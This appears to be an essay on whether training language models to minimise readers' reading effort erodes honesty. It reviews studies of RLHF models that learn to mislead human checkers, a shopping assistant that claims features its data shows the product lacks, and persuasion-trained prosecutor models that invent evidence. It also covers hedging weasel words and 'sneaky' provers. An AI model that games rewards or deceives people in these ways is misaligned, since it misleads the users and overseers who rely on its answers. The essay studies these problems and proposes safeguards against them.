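Changing 1391 to 1931 cuts reading time by 413 ms, and changing 1931 to the correct date cuts it by only another 7 ms. A model that has no record of the date can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty with a plausible guess. With synthetic gaze, the remaining 7 ms difference would probably disappear.

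The penalty does some good by discouraging obvious errors, such as the claim that a steel bridge opened in 1391, but readers could catch those themselves. They depend on the writer to get plausible dates right, and the penalty does little to discourage a date that is plausible but wrong.

### Correct answers that surprise people

A desert is a place with very little rain or snow, so the largest one in the world is in Antarctica, though many people would guess Africa. Suppose the developers use a small language model to estimate what readers expect, and it gives "Africa" a probability of 1/2 and "Antarctica" a probability of 1/32. The wrong answer then has a surprisal of 1 bit and the correct one has a surprisal of 5 bits.

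At 2 to 4 ms per bit, the correct answer takes only about 8 to 16 ms longer to read. No reader would mind, but even a small difference in reward can change a model's answers if training is strong enough. Suppose the model in training answers correctly 80% of the time, and its reward is minus the surprisal of its answer in bits. Under the training rule used earlier to illustrate over-optimisation, the odds of the correct answer shrink by a factor of exp(4/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

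| Optimisation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| λ = 4 | 60% |
| λ = 2 | 35% |
| λ = 1 | 7% |

A more knowledgeable language model would probably penalise "Antarctica" less, but it would also predict reading times less well. The more closely the penalty matches what readers expect, the more it discourages a model from correcting their misconceptions. Penalties based on real readers could have the same problem, since people put more effort into a news article that corrected what they had just read.

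A writer can prepare readers for a surprising answer, for example with "A desert is a place with very little rain or snow, so the largest is in Antarctica." The explanation probably makes "Antarctica" easier to predict, but it also makes the answer longer.

### Doubts and corrections

Whether a model benefits from adding an explanation or a doubt depends on how the developers measure effort. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a phone supports 5G. Here are three possible answers with made-up reading times:

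| Answer | Words | Time per word | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It supports 5G." | 3 | 260 ms | 0.78 s |
| "It does not support 5G." | 5 | 240 ms | 1.20 s |
| "The listing does not say whether it supports 5G." | 9 | 220 ms | 1.98 s |

A reward for low total reading time favours the answer "It supports 5G", and a reward for low reading time per word favours the answer that the listing doesn't specify. Neither preference depends on what is in the listing.

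Rewarding low time per word could therefore lead a model to express more doubt than the evidence justifies. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists "weasel words" as one way that models disregard the truth. An example is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", which uses easy words but commits the seller to almost nothing.

There is a little evidence that models can learn such habits from a reward for easy wording. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to rewrite scientific abstracts, rewarding common words and short sentences. The researchers checked ten rewrites from each of the final models and found no invented claims. But when they informally checked models trained for too long, they found some hallucinations, which were simple, overly hedged or very short expressions. Some models also added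 phrases such as "All rights reserved", which made the text score as easier. When the reward was only a readability formula, the model often shortened its output drastically, sometimes to a single sentence.

Such a reward could also discourage explicit corrections. Suppose a chatbot has told a patient to take two tablets, and the right dose is one. "I was wrong earlier. Take one tablet, not two" is longer than "Take one tablet", and the patient may go back to reread the earlier message. A penalty on total reading time or rereading would favour the shorter version, even though a patient who reads it might miss the change and keep taking two.

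### A test with a readability formula

The experiment closest to a direct test used a readability formula in place of reading times. In *RepQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer health questions from the public. The reward was highest for answers at grade 6 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula with no medical terms, and it included a penalty for trivial answers. To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each answer to another language model, which used it to answer a multiple-choice question.

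The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The first figure in each pair is for a model only asked to write simply, and the second is for the same model after one version of the training.

| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 73.0 → 64.8 | 69.8 → 75.5 |
| Facts | 74.6 → 68.0 | 69.2 → 76.3 |
| Definitions | 86.6 → 85.1 | 85.1 → 91.0 |
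| Reasons | 82.6 → 75.4 | 79.7 → 82.6 |

Compared with asking for easy text, training for readability made Llama less accurate and Qwen more accurate. Qwen scored even higher when it was not asked to write simply, at 92.5% for definitions and 86.2% for reasons. Qwen therefore lost some accuracy by writing more simply in both cases, but it lost less with training.

In the two answers that Qiu and colleagues examined closely, the trained model left out important facts. One answer, about cholesterol drugs, named statins but covered the other types in one vague sentence. A patient who can't take statins would not learn what else to ask about. The experiment did not test whether the model still had the missing information, so it shows a loss of accuracy but not necessarily of honesty.

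### Does easy text seem truer?

Easy text would be more dangerous if its ease also made people believe it. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. Students more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people accepted the easily read statements more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the others at about chance.

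The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings of truth follow a normal distribution, a person would rate a random easy statement as truer than a random hard one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if ease had no effect.

Newer work casts doubt on even this small effect. In two experiments reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them to be truer. Unexpected changes in contrast, which earlier researchers had thought were important, made no difference either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had believed.

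There is much stronger evidence that people are more likely to believe statements they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). On the same assumption as before, a person would rate a repeated statement above a new one about 60% of the time. The effect varied a lot between studies, depending on what people were told to do when they first saw the statements, how long they saw them, and whether they had cues about which were true.

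*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* found shorter reading times for repeated statements, along with a bias towards answering "true". But repetition also makes a statement familiar, so we can't attribute the whole bias to ease of reading.

People are also less vulnerable when they are thinking about accuracy. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic et al., 2025) found no effect of repetition then, whether people had seen a lot of advertising or a little. Someone checking a chatbot's answer for mistakes may therefore be safer than someone reading it casually.

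A language model can change its wording more easily than its font, so experiments on wording are more relevant. Earlier research suggested that people find concrete statements truer than abstract ones. Henderson tried to reproduce this in two experiments for a thesis and found no effect large enough to be of interest.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that giving more credence to repeated statements makes people's beliefs more accurate when the source is usually truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. Ease of reading may also be a useful cue to truth, since readers will have met many true statements before and so find them easier to read. A reward that made false statements just as easy to read would make this cue less reliable, and readers who still relied on it would be wrong more often.

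On this evidence, easier wording alone would probably not make a false claim much more convincing. The greater concern is that training removes the visible errors that might have made readers suspicious.

### Models trained on approval and persuasion

Researchers have trained models on other human reactions that don't depend directly on the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one of the story tests, people accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

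People usually checked the programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, but many of its programs were still wrong. As with the bridge, the model benefits from removing only the errors that someone will notice.

However, the story results have a serious flaw. A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. After the critics fixed these and some smaller problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept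 that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The critique is reassuring about ordinary training, where developers can give the reward model the information it needs, but less so about a reward for easy reading. A reward model that never sees the story can reward an answer only for sounding right. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know when the bridge opened can judge a date only by whether it sounds right, and measuring that reader's eye movements more accurately would not show whether the date is correct.

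Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about honesty, because they compared a model's statements with the information it had. In their tests, a shopping assistant described products to customers who could see only the prices. The table shows how often the assistant said a product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
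|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than less able to identify it.

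Training for persuasion can have similar effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended on how far a juror, played by another language model, moved towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The models also became worse at recognising that their claims were unsupported, so not all of the invention was deception. Honest methods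 such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them over invention.

These experiments probably overstate how much a reward for easy reading would harm honesty on its own. A false "It supports 5G" pleases a shopper much more than a true "It does not support 5G", but it is only slightly quicker to read. A penalty on reading effort would therefore give a model less reason to invent good news than a reward for pleasing people would, though it could still discourage the model from admitting that it doesn't know. But developers would probably combine the penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices. The model being trained would then have a reason to please people and a further reason to leave out qualifications.

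### Clear text is easier to check

The best argument on the other side is that a reward for clarity could make errors harder to hide, because readers find mistakes more easily in clear writing. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model wrote less readable programs, which may have made the people checking them more likely to accept wrong ones.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested a related idea on school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard for people to evaluate. They then tried a method with two models, repeating these steps over several rounds:

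1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts. In its "helpful" role it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions of both kinds, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

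As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the training had used only the small verifier and no human judges. Training a model to be convincing thus helped people when the reward also required correct answers, and misled them when it required wrong ones. A penalty on reading effort, without a check on accuracy, would not require answers to be either correct or wrong.

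Making solutions easy to check also made them less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy with the method, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution without changing the answer. On their own test, the rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the original solver and 22.3% for a prover that had to do both jobs. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

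A solution that is easy to check may take longer to read, because it has to show the steps. A reward for low total reading time could encourage leaving out the steps that would have revealed a mistake.

### How developers could protect honesty

Kim and Lee's method suggests a safer way to reward reading ease. Developers could settle the content of an answer first, including its qualifications, and then compare only versions that keep all of it. They would never compare a version containing "Africa" with one containing "Antarctica", because changing the continent changes the content. The rewriting would not correct errors in the original answer, so developers would have to check for those separately.

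Automatic checks can help to enforce this, but they need to be sensitive to small changes. *RLDE* (2026), a system for editing documents, rewards readability and subtracts points if an edit changes the meaning or shortens the text too much:

length penalty = max(0, minimum share − new length / old length)

If the minimum share is 0.8, cutting a paragraph to half its length adds a penalty of 0.3 points before weighting. *RLDE* measures how well the meaning is preserved by how similar the two versions are overall. Changing "The drug may improve sleep" to "The drug improves sleep" might barely affect either penalty, so developers would also need to check how certain each claim sounds.

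Scoring accuracy separately is safer than relying on a general score to include it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards factual accuracy and adds separate rewards for general quality and length. Its length penalty applies only to answers that approach a set limit, so a model gains nothing by dropping a short warning from an already short answer.

Adding a score for ease to a score for accuracy can still let ease outweigh accuracy. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for being correct and loses *w* points for each bit of surprisal. "Antarctica" has 4 more bits than "Africa", so the correct answer scores higher only if *w* is below 0.25. If a correct answer had 10 more bits than the familiar wrong one, *w* would have to be below 0.1. It would be safer to reward ease only in answers that have already passed an accuracy check.

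No single safeguard is likely to be enough. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples, and penalties for misconduct. Training the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest.

Developers could also run the missing experiment by training two copies of a model with the same reward for accuracy and adding a penalty on reading effort to only one. They could then compare each copy's statements with the information it had, as Liang and colleagues did. They could also ask readers to look for errors and count how many wrong answers those readers accept from each copy.
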